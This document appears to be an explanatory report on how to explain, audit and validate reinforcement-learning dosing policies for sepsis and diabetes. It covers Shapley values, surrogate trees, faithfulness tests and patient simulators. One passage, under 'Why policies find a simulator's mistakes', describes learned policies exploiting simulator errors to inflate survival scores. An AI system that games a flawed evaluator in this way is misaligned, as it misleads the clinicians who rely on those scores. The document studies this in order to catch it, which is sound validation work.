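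Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, prove that Shapley values are the only way to divide a change in a policy's output among its inputs that meets four fairness conditions. The shares must add up to the whole change. Inputs that contribute equally must get equal shares, and an input that never contributes must get nothing. If two policies take turns at random, an input's share must be the average of its shares under each, weighted by how likely each policy is to be used.

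The proof doesn't settle what the policy would do when an input is unknown, and the answer can change the explanation. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have low pressure, 50 have high lactate and 40 have both. A policy starts noradrenaline whenever the pressure is low and doesn't use lactate. For a patient with both problems, the chance of treatment is 0.5 when neither measurement is known. When only her lactate is known, it is 0.8, because 40 of the 50 patients with high lactate also have low pressure. Lactate therefore gets a share of 0.15 and pressure 0.35, so the explanation gives 30 per cent of the credit to a measurement that doesn't affect the policy's decision.

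The other common approach draws the missing value from all 100 patients, regardless of their lactate. Lactate then gets zero and pressure gets 0.5, which is correct for this policy. But it treats the inputs as independent, so it can produce the same impossible patients as shuffling. A reviewer has to know which approach the software uses before reading its charts.

Beechey and colleagues mainly use the first approach, drawing patients from the states the policy would visit. In a game, they can let the agent play and count how often each state occurs. Hospital records contain only the states that clinicians' treatment produced, so if the policy would treat patients very differently, Shapley values from those records describe its decisions for the wrong mix of patients. The 47 inputs also form far too many groups to evaluate them all, so software estimates the values from a sample of groups.

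Readers can also mistake what a chart explains. Beechey and colleagues distinguish explanations of *behaviour*, *outcomes* and *predictions*. In their example, a car turns right because a road sign points that way, but the left-hand route is equally long, so the arrow determines the turn without affecting the length of the journey. The distance on the sign helps to predict that length, although the car never uses it. In sepsis, age may strongly predict death without changing the recommended dose. A chart that explains the policy's predicted value could then put age at the top, and a doctor could easily read age as the reason for the dose. Gross's two methods also differ in this way, since permutation measured changes in behaviour and pruning measured changes in survival within the model.

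Rankings of the factors that most influence a model may not carry over to another hospital. *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care* used Shapley values to interpret a model that estimates which of two kinds of breathing support suits a patient. Severity of illness and recent anaesthesia or painkillers ranked highest at one Californian hospital, while laboratory results and signs of organ dysfunction mattered more at another. A developer citing such a ranking for the vasopressor adviser has to compute it on patients from the unit named in the adviser's statement of use.

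### Varying one input at a time

A more direct method is to vary one measurement over a plausible range and plot the dose the policy recommends. Doctors can say in advance roughly what the curve should look like, so the result is easier to judge than a ranking.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) audited two sepsis policies in this way, with expectations taken from international treatment guidelines. One policy, MedDT, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, the opposite of what the guidelines would suggest. The other, HCT-RL, which used several safeguards against confounding, responded consistently with the guidelines. Standard measures of a policy's quality had not detected MedDT's problem.

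Patients with very high lactate are often dying, and their doctors may have moved to comfort care and reduced the vasopressor. A policy that imitates the records without information about that decision learns to withdraw treatment from anyone with the same lactate, including patients who could recover. Ren and Liao call this failure "toxic mimicry". The policies of Nanayakkara and colleagues learned from outcomes instead, and the same missing information may have pushed them the other way, towards giving vasopressors to nearly everyone close to death.

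The audit appears as an abstract for a November 2026 conference and doesn't include how far the dose fell or how many patients this affected. An unexpected curve also isn't always a fault. For example, lactate can rise because the liver is failing, and more noradrenaline won't correct that.

The method's main weakness is that it changes one input while holding the others fixed. In a real patient, lactate rarely goes from 2 to 10 mmol/L while acidity, urine output and blood pressure stay the same, so the policy may be extrapolating at the far end of the curve. A reviewer should count how many recorded patients resemble each point and mark the part of the curve with almost none. An average curve can also be flat because the dose rises with lactate in half the patients and falls in the other half. If the policy is small enough for neural-network verification, the developer can prove that the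 dose never falls as lactate rises within a stated range.

### Decision trees and readable policies

A reviewer may prefer one description of the whole policy to thousands of explanations of single doses. The usual method is to run the policy on many patient states, record its doses, and train a simple *surrogate* model, such as a decision tree, to reproduce them. A tree for the vasopressor adviser might first check whether pressure is below 62, then whether lactate is above 4, and give a rate at the end of each branch. Gross notes that Komorowski and colleagues explained the AI Clinician through a surrogate model.

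The main measure of a surrogate is its *fidelity*, the share of states in which it gives the same dose as the policy. At 95 per cent fidelity, the surrogate's dose would differ from the policy's at least once in 18 decisions for about 60 per cent of patients, if the errors were independent. The errors may also cluster in rare patients, because a small tree will tend to fit common ones better. It may therefore describe the policy well for routine shock and badly for shock with heart failure. A reviewer should ask for fidelity in each group that doctors consider high-risk, and in the states that the policy's own doses would produce.

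If the developer uses the decision tree itself as the policy, the explanation matches the policy exactly, and doctors can delete a dangerous branch before anyone uses the policy. But larger trees are harder to read, and a tree with ten yes-or-no questions on each path can have 1,024 endings. Doctors can also inspect the AI Clinician's table of 750 states, but a row that gives a dose for "state 412" means nothing to them until somebody describes the patients in that state.

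Tao, Qin and colleagues, in *Delphi* (2026), combine a network with readable rules for sepsis. Some of the rules come from guidelines. The others come from a trained network, by a procedure that drops rules which apply too rarely and favours the measurements with the most influence on the network's values. One rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose if pressure is low and lactate is high. Each condition gets a score between 0 and 1. A pressure of 55 scores 0.88 for "low" and a lactate of 3.8 scores 0.66 for "high". Multiplying the two by the rule's learned confidence of 0.8 gives a support of 0.46 for that dose. (The paper rounds along the way and gets 0.50.)

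Delphi weighs this support against a neural network's values, so the rules don't fully determine the dose. A language model then writes the explanation from the patient's data, the network's values and the active rules. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) also uses a language model to justify its policy's decisions, drawing on retrieved medical knowledge. In both systems, the language model writes the text after the decision is made. A language model that knows the guidelines can write a persuasive reason for almost any ordinary dose. A simple test is to give it a randomly chosen dose and ask doctors whether the justification seems worse than the one for the policy's actual choice.

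Eight intensive-care doctors rated Delphi's recommendations for 50 patients. On a seven-point scale, they gave it 5.40 for understandability, against 4.96 for what the patients' own doctors had done. In a smaller comparison, it scored 4.8 against 4.5 for an earlier kind of policy without explanations, but the policies themselves also differed, so the higher score can't be credited to the explanations alone. When the doctors rejected a recommendation, the most common reason, at 30 per cent, was that it left out key factors. These ratings measure how reasonable the advice looked, so they aren't evidence that the written reasons produced the dose.

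### Finding the patients behind an estimate

The methods so far explain doses, but a reviewer can also ask which recorded patients an estimate of the policy's value depends on. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues developed a method for this in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020). It finds the observations whose removal would change the estimate most and shows a selection of them to medical experts. If the experts find an error or an unusual patient among them, the estimate is in doubt. The team tested the method on medical simulations and real intensive-care data, and found limitations in the evaluations.

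For weighted importance sampling the calculation is short. Removing patient *j*, with weight *w*ⱼ and reward *G*ⱼ, changes the estimate by

$$\hat V_{-j}-\hat V=-\frac{w_j\,(G_j-\hat V)}{\sum_i w_i-w_j}$$

In the earlier example, 103 patients matched the AI Clinician throughout, 100 with a weight of 165 and three with a weight of 4,900. If 80 of the 100 survived, along with all three of the others, the estimated survival is 89.4 per cent. Removing one of the 80 survivors lowers the estimate by 0.06 percentage points, while removing one of the three lowers it by 2.0. If a doctor checked the charts and found that one of the three had died, the estimate would drop to 73.7 per cent, so those three charts deserve more of the reviewer's time than the other 100.

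In the example, removing all three patients together lowers the estimate by 9.4 points, more than three times the effect of removing one, so a search that removes patients one at a time can understate how fragile the result is. Such a search will also miss any error that affects every patient, such as states that all contain measurements taken after the treatment decision, because no patient stands out.

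Measuring exactly how each patient's data affects a neural network would require retraining it without each patient in turn. *Influence functions* avoid this by calculating how a tiny change in one record's weight would alter the trained model, then extrapolating to removing the record altogether. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses them to trace a robot's performance to its training examples. The extrapolation is only approximate, but a reviewer can check it by retraining without the few records it ranks highest.

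Other researchers trace a policy's decisions back to its training. *D'BEAST* (2026), a paper on self-driving agents, describes earlier work that groups similar trajectories, retrains the policy without each group in turn, and records which decisions change. The paper's own method replays the training log exactly and can remove either a whole learning step or only the penalty attached to it. A method like this could show which of the AI Clinician's doses depended on the 30-point penalty that Festor and colleagues added.

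Tracing a policy's decisions to its training records becomes harder once the policy affects its own future data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that the influence of a record then has two meanings, which are the same when the data are fixed. Suppose the vasopressor adviser learns from a patient in its first year and is retrained in its second. The reviewer can ask how the retrained version would differ if that patient's record were missing but all the later records stayed the same. The reviewer can also ask how it would differ if the first version had never learned from the patient, and so might have given other advice and produced other records. The hospital can answer the first question by retraining, but to answer the second it would need to know how patients would have responded to advice they never received.

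### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine the numbers a neural network computes between its inputs and its output. In *probing*, they train a small model to read a quantity, such as the severity of illness, from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the network carries this information, but the information may have no effect on the dose the policy chooses.

To find out what drives a policy's decisions, researchers have to change its internal numbers and watch the output. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with an agent that solves puzzles by pushing boxes. The researchers located the agent's internal representations of directions and added them at chosen squares of the puzzle. The agent's internal plan changed to match, for example by taking a longer route than necessary. This is much stronger evidence than a probe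 provides, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the predicted effect followed.

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for a treatment policy. The closest work on sepsis dosing is *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, 2025). Gao trained a network to summarise irregular intensive-care records and made its summary correlate with three standard severity scores. Policies that used a stable summary had an estimated return above 0.9, compared with near zero for an unstable one. The summary clearly contains information about severity, since the training rewarded that, but this does not establish that a policy raises the dose *because* of severity. An intervention could test whether it does.

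*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) examines a network that models hospital records but doesn't recommend treatment. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal numbers as many separate features, few of them active at a time, in the hope that each has a clear meaning. Near the input, 45.7 per cent of the features responded to a single kind of entry in the record. Deeper in the network only 0.5 per cent did, and a typical feature covered about 30 kinds of entry from several clinical categories. The rewriting also lost information, so an explanation built on these features would leave out part of what the network had stored. Predictions of death in the MIMIC-IV database ranked a patient who died above a survivor 91 per cent of the time when they used the original numbers, and 84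 per cent of the time when they used the features.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successes in mechanistic interpretability involve narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that few findings have so far improved performance. A hospital can answer more of its questions about the vasopressor adviser, with less work, by varying an input than by studying the policy's internals. Internal methods may become worthwhile if a policy is too large to test input by input.

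### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The best-known test of explanations in reinforcement learning comes from video games. A *saliency map* colours the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that together made 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on such maps. The papers backed only three of the claims with further experiments.

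Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind. In the game Breakout, the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and the maps light up around a tunnel through the wall. Observers had concluded that the agent aims at tunnels. If it did, the highlight should follow the tunnel when somebody moves it. When the team shifted the wall sideways, the highlight changed with the tunnel's position. In another game, Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score. When the team altered the score in four ways, the agent played worse, to different degrees, but the maps hardly changed. Enemies in Amidar also seemed to light up as they approached the player, but measurement showed no meaningful link between highlighting and distance.

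They conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them, and they propose writing a testable claim in three parts: the highlighted feature, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should result. For the policy that Gross examined, the claim would be that the previous fluid dose is important because the policy has learned to repeat it, so the recommended dose will rise and fall with the previous one even when the patient's condition stays the same. Anyone with the trained network can test this claim in an afternoon.

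Later work has mostly measured faithfulness with numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines two common measures. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the output falls when the reviewer removes the inputs named in the explanation, and a large fall is good. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls when the reviewer keeps only those inputs, and a small fall is good. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same approach for whole agents, measuring the fall in performance. In medicine, a reviewer can observe that fall only in a simulator or a model like ICU-Sepsis.

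The two measures can disagree. Take the invented policy again, with its dose of 0.30, and two rival explanations.

| Explanation of the dose | Fall when this input is removed | Fall when only this input is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| High lactate | 0 | 0.10 |

The Shapley values ranked pressure and lactate equal, but pressure is the better explanation by comprehensiveness and lactate is the better one by sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines such reversals and treats them as a practical problem for developers and auditors. A developer who can pick the measure after seeing the results can make either explanation look good, so the safety case should name the measure in advance and tie it to a question. For example, a hospital could use comprehensiveness to find out whether a missing lactate result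 would change the dose, or sufficiency to find out whether a high lactate alone would trigger treatment.

Some tests of an explanation are too easy to pass. Shapley values add up to the change in output by definition, so checking that they do is no evidence that the explanation is faithful. Other tests are unfair because they use kinds of patients the policy was not trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for faithfulness. The explanation must predict, within a stated margin, what happens when somebody changes the inputs, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Setting a blood pressure to zero would fail the second condition. Hiding a lactate result would meet it only if the developer had trained the policy on patients without one.

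*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) shows that even a popular method can be unreliable. It compares Shapley scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. The scores had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and no significant correlation with its direction. The figures may differ for a dosing policy, but if the scores gave the wrong direction there, a doctor could believe that high lactate had raised a dose when it had lowered it.

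A quick way to check an explanation is to replace the trained network with one whose connections are random and produce the explanation again. If the new explanation looks much the same, it describes the patient data and not the policy. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) cites work on image models showing that reviewers must test whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned, and can't judge it by appearance. A developer can also build a test policy with a known flaw, such as a dose that depends on the day of the week, and see whether the explanation method finds it.

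### Whether explanations are needed at all

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 paper that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that always matched an opaque model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which ones. She also argued that readable models are usually as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so, when the data are structured and the measurements are meaningful.

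The philosopher Alex John London argued in the same year that medicine has never required explanations of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they accepted lithium for bipolar disorder because evidence showed that it worked. Plausible theories of mechanism have also led doctors to harmful treatments. In his view, carefully testing a system's accuracy and reliability matters more than explaining how it reaches its answer.

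In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam doubted that current methods could explain a decision about an individual patient well enough for a doctor to rely on the explanation. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a model without showing what in that part mattered, and people tend to assume it was whatever would have mattered to them. They recommend thorough validation instead, but accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

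Research on sepsis offers some support for their doubts. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of sepsis prediction models, found 64 studies that explained their models' predictions, most often with SHAP or similar methods. The inputs ranked as important were usually plausible, such as age and lactate. Few of the studies showed how an explanation would change what a doctor does or improve a patient's outcome. The review also warns that an important input may not be a cause of the outcome. A high vasopressor dose, for example, may rank highly only because very sick patients receive it.

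London's argument is still hard to apply to sepsis policies because they lack the outcome evidence that would make explanations unnecessary. The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect, since a trial of aspirin tests the same drug in every patient, whereas a trial of a policy tests hundreds of different recommendations, some in only a handful of patients. Unlike aspirin's chemistry, a policy's inputs may also change when a hospital buys new monitors. Even after a successful trial, the hospital would need to know which inputs the policy depends on to judge when a change calls for new tests.

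Rudin's argument is stronger here than in image analysis, because sepsis policies use only a few dozen familiar measurements. A readable policy can still be wrong. For example, a small tree trained on the same records as MedDT might contain a branch that lowers noradrenaline when lactate is above 8, but a doctor could see that branch and remove it. A developer who prefers a neural network should have to show that it improves on the readable policy, but the usual estimates from old records are too imprecise to detect a small advantage. Without that evidence, the readable policy is the safer default.

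Developers' own audits are therefore the best use of introspection on networks, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use. Such audits revealed both the dependence on the previous fluid dose and the falling response to lactate, and neither finding required a doctor to interpret a chart while treating a patient. For the vasopressor adviser, a small decision tree would also come closer to meeting the FDA's condition that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation. A chart of Shapley values beside a network's dose would list inputs but give doctors no way to check whether the dose follows from them.

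## Testing in patient simulators

A developer can't use hospital records alone to test requirements that cover a whole course of treatment, such as a limit on how many reviews in a row a patient spends below 65 mmHg. A patient simulator is a computer model that takes a patient's condition and a dose and calculates the patient's next condition. The policy then chooses another dose, and this repeats until the simulated patient recovers, dies or reaches a time limit. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that insulin controllers need this kind of test because checking each part of the code and the connections between parts doesn't show how the whole algorithm interacts with a patient's metabolism.

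Simulation is also fast. *Diabetes Technology* reports that one simulator runs 24 hours of automatic insulin control in under two seconds. At that speed, simulating a year of treatment for 100 virtual patients takes about 20 hours. How much a developer can learn from these simulations depends on where the virtual patients come from.

### Simulators built from physiology

The UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes uses equations for processes that physiologists have measured. It divides the body into compartments, such as the stomach, the gut and the blood, and calculates how fast glucose and insulin move between them. It also models the errors of glucose sensors and insulin pumps. A virtual patient is one set of values for the quantities in the equations, such as how strongly insulin lowers glucose. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the original team created 300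 virtual patients (100 each of adults, adolescents and children) by drawing these values from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes.

The simulator has had important gaps. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the 2008 version underestimated low glucose, so a controller tested in it would have looked safer than it was. In 2013 the developers changed how insulin acts at low glucose levels and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Neither version included the changes in insulin sensitivity over a day or the rise in glucose that many patients have before breakfast, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve in the morning and the evening, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains. A 2017 version added both, but *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop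 Therapies* used a commercial version that still lacked the daily variation. A developer who reports results from "the UVA/Padova simulator" should therefore name the version.

*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator doesn't model physical activity. That omission is serious for a device that people wear all day. Exercise explained the long, unexpected falls in glucose that Venugopalan and colleagues reviewed with their one full user.

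### What the FDA accepted it for

According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, the FDA accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in the design and safety testing of automatic insulin controllers. Developers can therefore submit simulated results instead of animal results when applying to begin a human trial. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* adds that the acceptance covers preclinical tests of certain insulin treatments, including new forms of insulin and glucose sensors. The acceptance doesn't replace the human trial or establish that any particular controller is safe, and it doesn't apply to a simulator of noradrenaline.

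Many papers call the simulator "FDA-approved", which makes the acceptance sound broader than it was. For example, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested a reinforcement-learning controller on 20 virtual patients in Simglucose, an open-source rewrite of the simulator, and cited the FDA's decision as a reason to trust the results. But that decision applied to the original program, so anyone who relies on a rewrite needs to first check that it produces the same results.

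Researchers also disagree about whether simulation has made animal studies unnecessary. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* claims that nobody has used animals to design insulin control algorithms since 2008. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* (2025) describes a team that returned to animal testing, arguing that no set of simulated scenarios can include every disturbance in a real test. Animal tests can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, but rats respond to insulin differently from people, so a rat study can also mislead.

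### Comparisons with real patients

The simulator has agreed with clinical data in most comparisons. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that the original version's results agreed with measurements in patients. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that glucose curves from the 2017 version closely matched those from patients' glucose monitors over a whole day.

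Some of these checks are weaker than they seem. Another simulator, from Oregon Health & Science University, includes exercise. Its developers used data from 20 patients to generate a virtual population. To check the simulator, they built a virtual twin of each of those patients and compared the time the twins and the patients spent in the target glucose range. A match with new patients would be more convincing, because these 20 had already helped to shape the model.

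A simulator that matches patient records under ordinary treatment may also be wrong about the effect of a different dose. Suppose a patient's glucose falls from 12 to 8 mmol/L after 2 units of insulin. In one simulator, the insulin causes the whole fall, at 2 mmol/L per unit. In another, the insulin causes half of it and the patient's recovery from an infection causes the rest. Both reproduce the recorded curve exactly. But for a dose of 4 units, the first predicts a glucose of 4 mmol/L, close to the lower clinical limit of 3.9, and the second predicts 6. Only data from similar patients who received larger doses can show which is right, and doctors can't overdose patients to collect it.

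*Diabetes Technology* rightly warns that good performance in the simulator doesn't guarantee good performance in people. It recommends simulation for testing extreme situations, checking that a controller is stable, and ruling out poor designs.

### Simulators fitted to hospital records

Sepsis has no equally trusted set of equations, so researchers often build simulators from past patients' records. *ICU-Sepsis* calculates its probabilities by counting transitions, as in the AI Clinician, but uses the counts only for treatments that doctors gave more than 20 times in a given state. For rarer treatments, it uses the average result of the more common ones.

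This rule is convenient for comparing learning algorithms, but it can make unusual doses look safer than they are. Suppose doctors never gave the maximum vasopressor dose in some state because it would have been dangerous. A policy that gives it there receives the average result of the treatments doctors did use. This partly explains why choosing at random among all 25 dose combinations gives 78 per cent survival in *ICU-Sepsis*, the same as the clinicians' estimated policy. Random doses of fluid and noradrenaline would almost certainly be much more dangerous in a real intensive care unit.

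The counts also carry over any confounding in the records, so vasopressors may appear to kill simulated patients.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. The team started with simplified equations for the patient's physiology and trained a neural network on MIMIC-III records to correct them. The network's inputs are the patient's condition, the treatment and the time until the next decision, so it can handle irregular intervals. The sepsis version has six physiological variables and three treatments, which a policy can adjust continuously. The team trained 770 patient models, each on one patient's record. Each record contains only one course of treatment, so a model's predictions for very different doses depend heavily on the simplified equations.

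### EpiCare's invented diseases

Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick instead invented the diseases in *EpiCare* (2024). A random number determines each disease's hidden states, its symptoms, and the chance that each of 16 treatments leads to remission. The policy observes only symptom scores. A course of treatment has at most eight steps, according to the data set's page on Hugging Face. It can end early with remission or with an adverse event, which becomes possible when symptoms are extreme.

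EpiCare's diseases are invented, so it leaves out everything specific to a real illness. Hargrave and colleagues warn against treating it as a model of any one disease. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), which uses EpiCare to test a learning method, adds that it is no substitute for clinical validation. But EpiCare lets researchers measure a policy's true value by running the policy in the simulator, then check whether the usual estimates from recorded data come close.

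### How small errors accumulate

A simulator can be nearly right at every step and still badly wrong about survival. Write *T* for the real probabilities of a patient's next state and *T̂* for the simulator's. Suppose that in every state *s* the difference between them is at most ε:

$$\frac12\sum_{s'}\big|T(s'\mid s,\pi(s))-\hat T(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\big|\le\varepsilon$$

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest error in the simulator's probability for any event at the next step. For example, if ε is 0.01 and the real chance of dying in the next four hours is 3 per cent, the simulator's estimate is between 2 and 4 per cent.

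Now imagine a real patient and a simulated one who start in the same state and receive the same dose. The two distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε, so it is possible to pair the random outcomes so that both patients move to the same next state with a probability of at least 0.99. If they do, the policy gives them the same dose again, and the argument repeats. After *H* steps, they are still together with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. One can survive while the other dies only if they have separated, so

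$$\big|\text{real survival}-\text{simulated survival}\big|\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, the right side is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18. The simulator's survival estimate can therefore be off by up to 18 percentage points after 20 four-hour decisions, which is just over three days of treatment.

An error that large can happen. If the simulator leaves out a complication that kills 1 per cent of patients at every step, and nobody dies of anything else, simulated survival is 100 per cent and real survival is 82 per cent. The gap is usually smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But a developer can't assume they will, because a missing complication shifts the estimate in the same direction every time. For an insulin controller that decides every ten minutes, the limit after one day is 76 points, which is too large to be useful. Its developer has to compare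 whole days of simulated and real treatment, as well as single steps.

An error of 1 per cent per step is also hard to achieve. If 21 patients received a treatment in some state and the true risk of death was 10 per cent, the standard error of the observed risk would be about 6.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 900 patients in the same state on the same treatment. The bound requires this accuracy in every state the policy can reach, including states that are rare in the records.

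### Why policies find a simulator's mistakes

A learning algorithm searches for the treatments with the best simulated results. Some treatments look good because they work, and others because the simulator is wrong about them. Because the algorithm chooses by simulated results alone, it tends to select treatments whose benefit the simulator overstates.

Suppose doctors used ten treatments in some state, each on 20 patients, and the true survival rate was 80 per cent for all ten. By chance alone, the highest recorded survival rate among the ten would average about 93 per cent. If each treatment had only five patients, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one treatment had no deaths. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest recorded survival rate in each of hundreds of states will base hundreds of its choices on lucky results like these.

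*ICU-Sepsis* reports what looks like this effect in a version of its simulator rebuilt with the original AI Clinician's lower threshold of five uses and otherwise unchanged. The highest possible survival rose from 88 to 96 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the records. Under the best policy, an average course of treatment lasted 24.8 steps, nearly twice the 13.3 in the records. The researchers suspected that the policy was exploiting rare treatments that had happened to turn out well, so they removed treatments at random and repeated the experiment 32 times. The results varied more in the rebuilt simulator, as one would expect if a few lucky treatments had produced the high score.

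Testing the policy in the simulator that trained it can't expose the problem, because the same lucky treatments are still there and the policy scores 96 per cent again. Simulating a million more patients would only make that figure more precise. A developer can instead split the past patients in half, build a simulator from each half, train the policy in one and test it in the other. In the example with ten treatments, the apparent 93 per cent would fall to about 80 in the second simulator. But the policy could still exploit any confounding, because both simulators would share it.

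Physiological simulators have the same weakness. A policy trained in a simulator that underestimates the risk of low glucose will learn to give too much insulin, because the excess rarely harms the simulated patients.

### Establishing a simulator's credibility

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a standard in 2018, V&V 40, that sets out a method for deciding how far to trust a medical simulation ("V&V" stands for "verification and validation"). The FDA built on it in its 2023 guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The guidance covers models based on physics or physiology and excludes purely data-driven ones, such as the simulator *ICU-Sepsis*, although the same questions are still worth asking about them.

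The vasopressor adviser's developer could apply the method to a small invented simulator of noradrenaline. Its one equation gives the rate of change of the mean arterial pressure *p* at an infusion rate *r*:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{1}{\tau}\left(p_0+E\,\frac{r}{r+r_{50}}-p\right)$$

Here *p*₀ is the pressure without the drug, *E* is the largest rise the drug can produce, *r*₅₀ is the rate that produces half of that rise, and τ is the response time. For a patient with *p*₀ = 55 mmHg, *E* = 40 mmHg, *r*₅₀ = 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute and τ = 5 minutes, a rate of 0.10 eventually raises the pressure to 68.3 mmHg.

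The developer first defines the question the simulator should help answer and its *context of use*, meaning its exact role in answering that question. Before any test in a hospital, the developer will use the simulator to look for sequences of suggested doses that leave a patient's blood pressure below 65 mmHg for four reviews in a row, but not to estimate deaths. The developer then judges the *model risk*, which depends on how much the decision relies on the simulator and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Low blood pressure can kill, but doctors will review every dose in the next stage of testing. If the developer wanted the simulator to replace that stage, the evidence for the simulator would have to be much stronger.

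*Code verification* checks that the program solves the equation correctly. For a constant rate, this equation has an exact solution, which shows that the pressure should rise from 55 to 63.4 after five minutes at a rate of 0.10. A simple program that moves forward one minute at a time gives 64.0. With half-minute steps it gives 63.7, so halving the step halves the error, as theory predicts for this type of program. If the error stayed the same, the developer would suspect a bug. The developer also has to choose a step short enough that the remaining error doesn't matter.

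*Validation* compares the simulator's predictions with data from patients whose records were not used to build it. The developer might take recorded dose changes from the named intensive care unit and have the simulator predict the pressure 30 minutes after each one. The developer should set the pass mark in advance, for example 90 per cent of predictions within 5 mmHg of the recorded pressure. Confounding makes this comparison difficult, because doctors often raise the dose while the patient is getting worse. The pressure may then stay flat although the drug is working, and a simulator fitted to such data would underestimate the effect of noradrenaline. Data from a study that varied the dose according to a fixed plan would be better.

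The developer also has to measure *uncertainty*. If *r*₅₀ could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40, the same patient's pressure at a rate of 0.10 could settle at values from 75 down to 63. The simulator alone can't determine whether this dose keeps the patient above 65, so the developer should test the adviser on virtual patients with *r*₅₀ values across that range and report the worst results.

Finally, the developer has to check whether the validation applies to the intended use. Validation against recorded doses of up to 0.30 provides little evidence about an adviser that can suggest 0.50. The equation also leaves out fluid, bleeding and heart failure. The developer could reasonably use it to find faults in how the adviser changes doses, but not to claim that the adviser is safe for patients with heart failure.

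### What EpiCare found about evaluation methods

Hargrave and colleagues used EpiCare to test learning algorithms and the usual ways of evaluating them. For each of eight invented diseases, they simulated a trial with 131,072 patients in which treatments were assigned at random, favouring those that worked better on average. They trained policies on the results and estimated their value from another 131,072 patients. They then ran each policy on 1,000 new patients to find its actual value.

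The table gives each estimation method's root-mean-square error, in reward points, for three of the seven learning algorithms. The direct method is a simple regression that predicts the remaining reward at each step.

| Estimation method | Behavioural cloning | Implicit Q-learning | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.1 | 37.7 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 35.0 | 10.7 |
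| Per-decision importance sampling | 2.3 | 38.3 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 6.7 | 30.7 | 46.9 |
| Direct method | 12.3 | 46.9 | 106.4 |

These errors are very large. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which re-ran the benchmark, reports an average score of −3.9 for random treatment across the eight diseases. Conservative Q-learning, which produced one of the best policies, scored 79.4 in the first disease. The direct method's error of 106 is larger than the difference between these two scores. The estimates were accurate mainly for policies that imitated the treatment in the data, and those policies need evaluation least.

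Much of the failure of importance sampling comes from how rarely a patient's treatments match the policy's at every step. If all 16 treatments had been equally likely at each step, only one patient in about 4.3 billion would have matched a given policy for all eight steps. Uneven treatment probabilities and early remissions make matches more common, but many estimates still depend on few patients. Hidden confounding didn't cause the failure, because the simulated trial assigned treatment at random.

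The learning algorithms did better than the estimates. Given the full data, conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and the older deep Q-network all had higher rewards and fewer adverse events than simulated standard care, which used each treatment's average effect but had no access to the patient's hidden state. The deep Q-network had a higher average reward than implicit Q-learning but caused more adverse events, so a developer who compared only their rewards would have chosen the less safe of the two.

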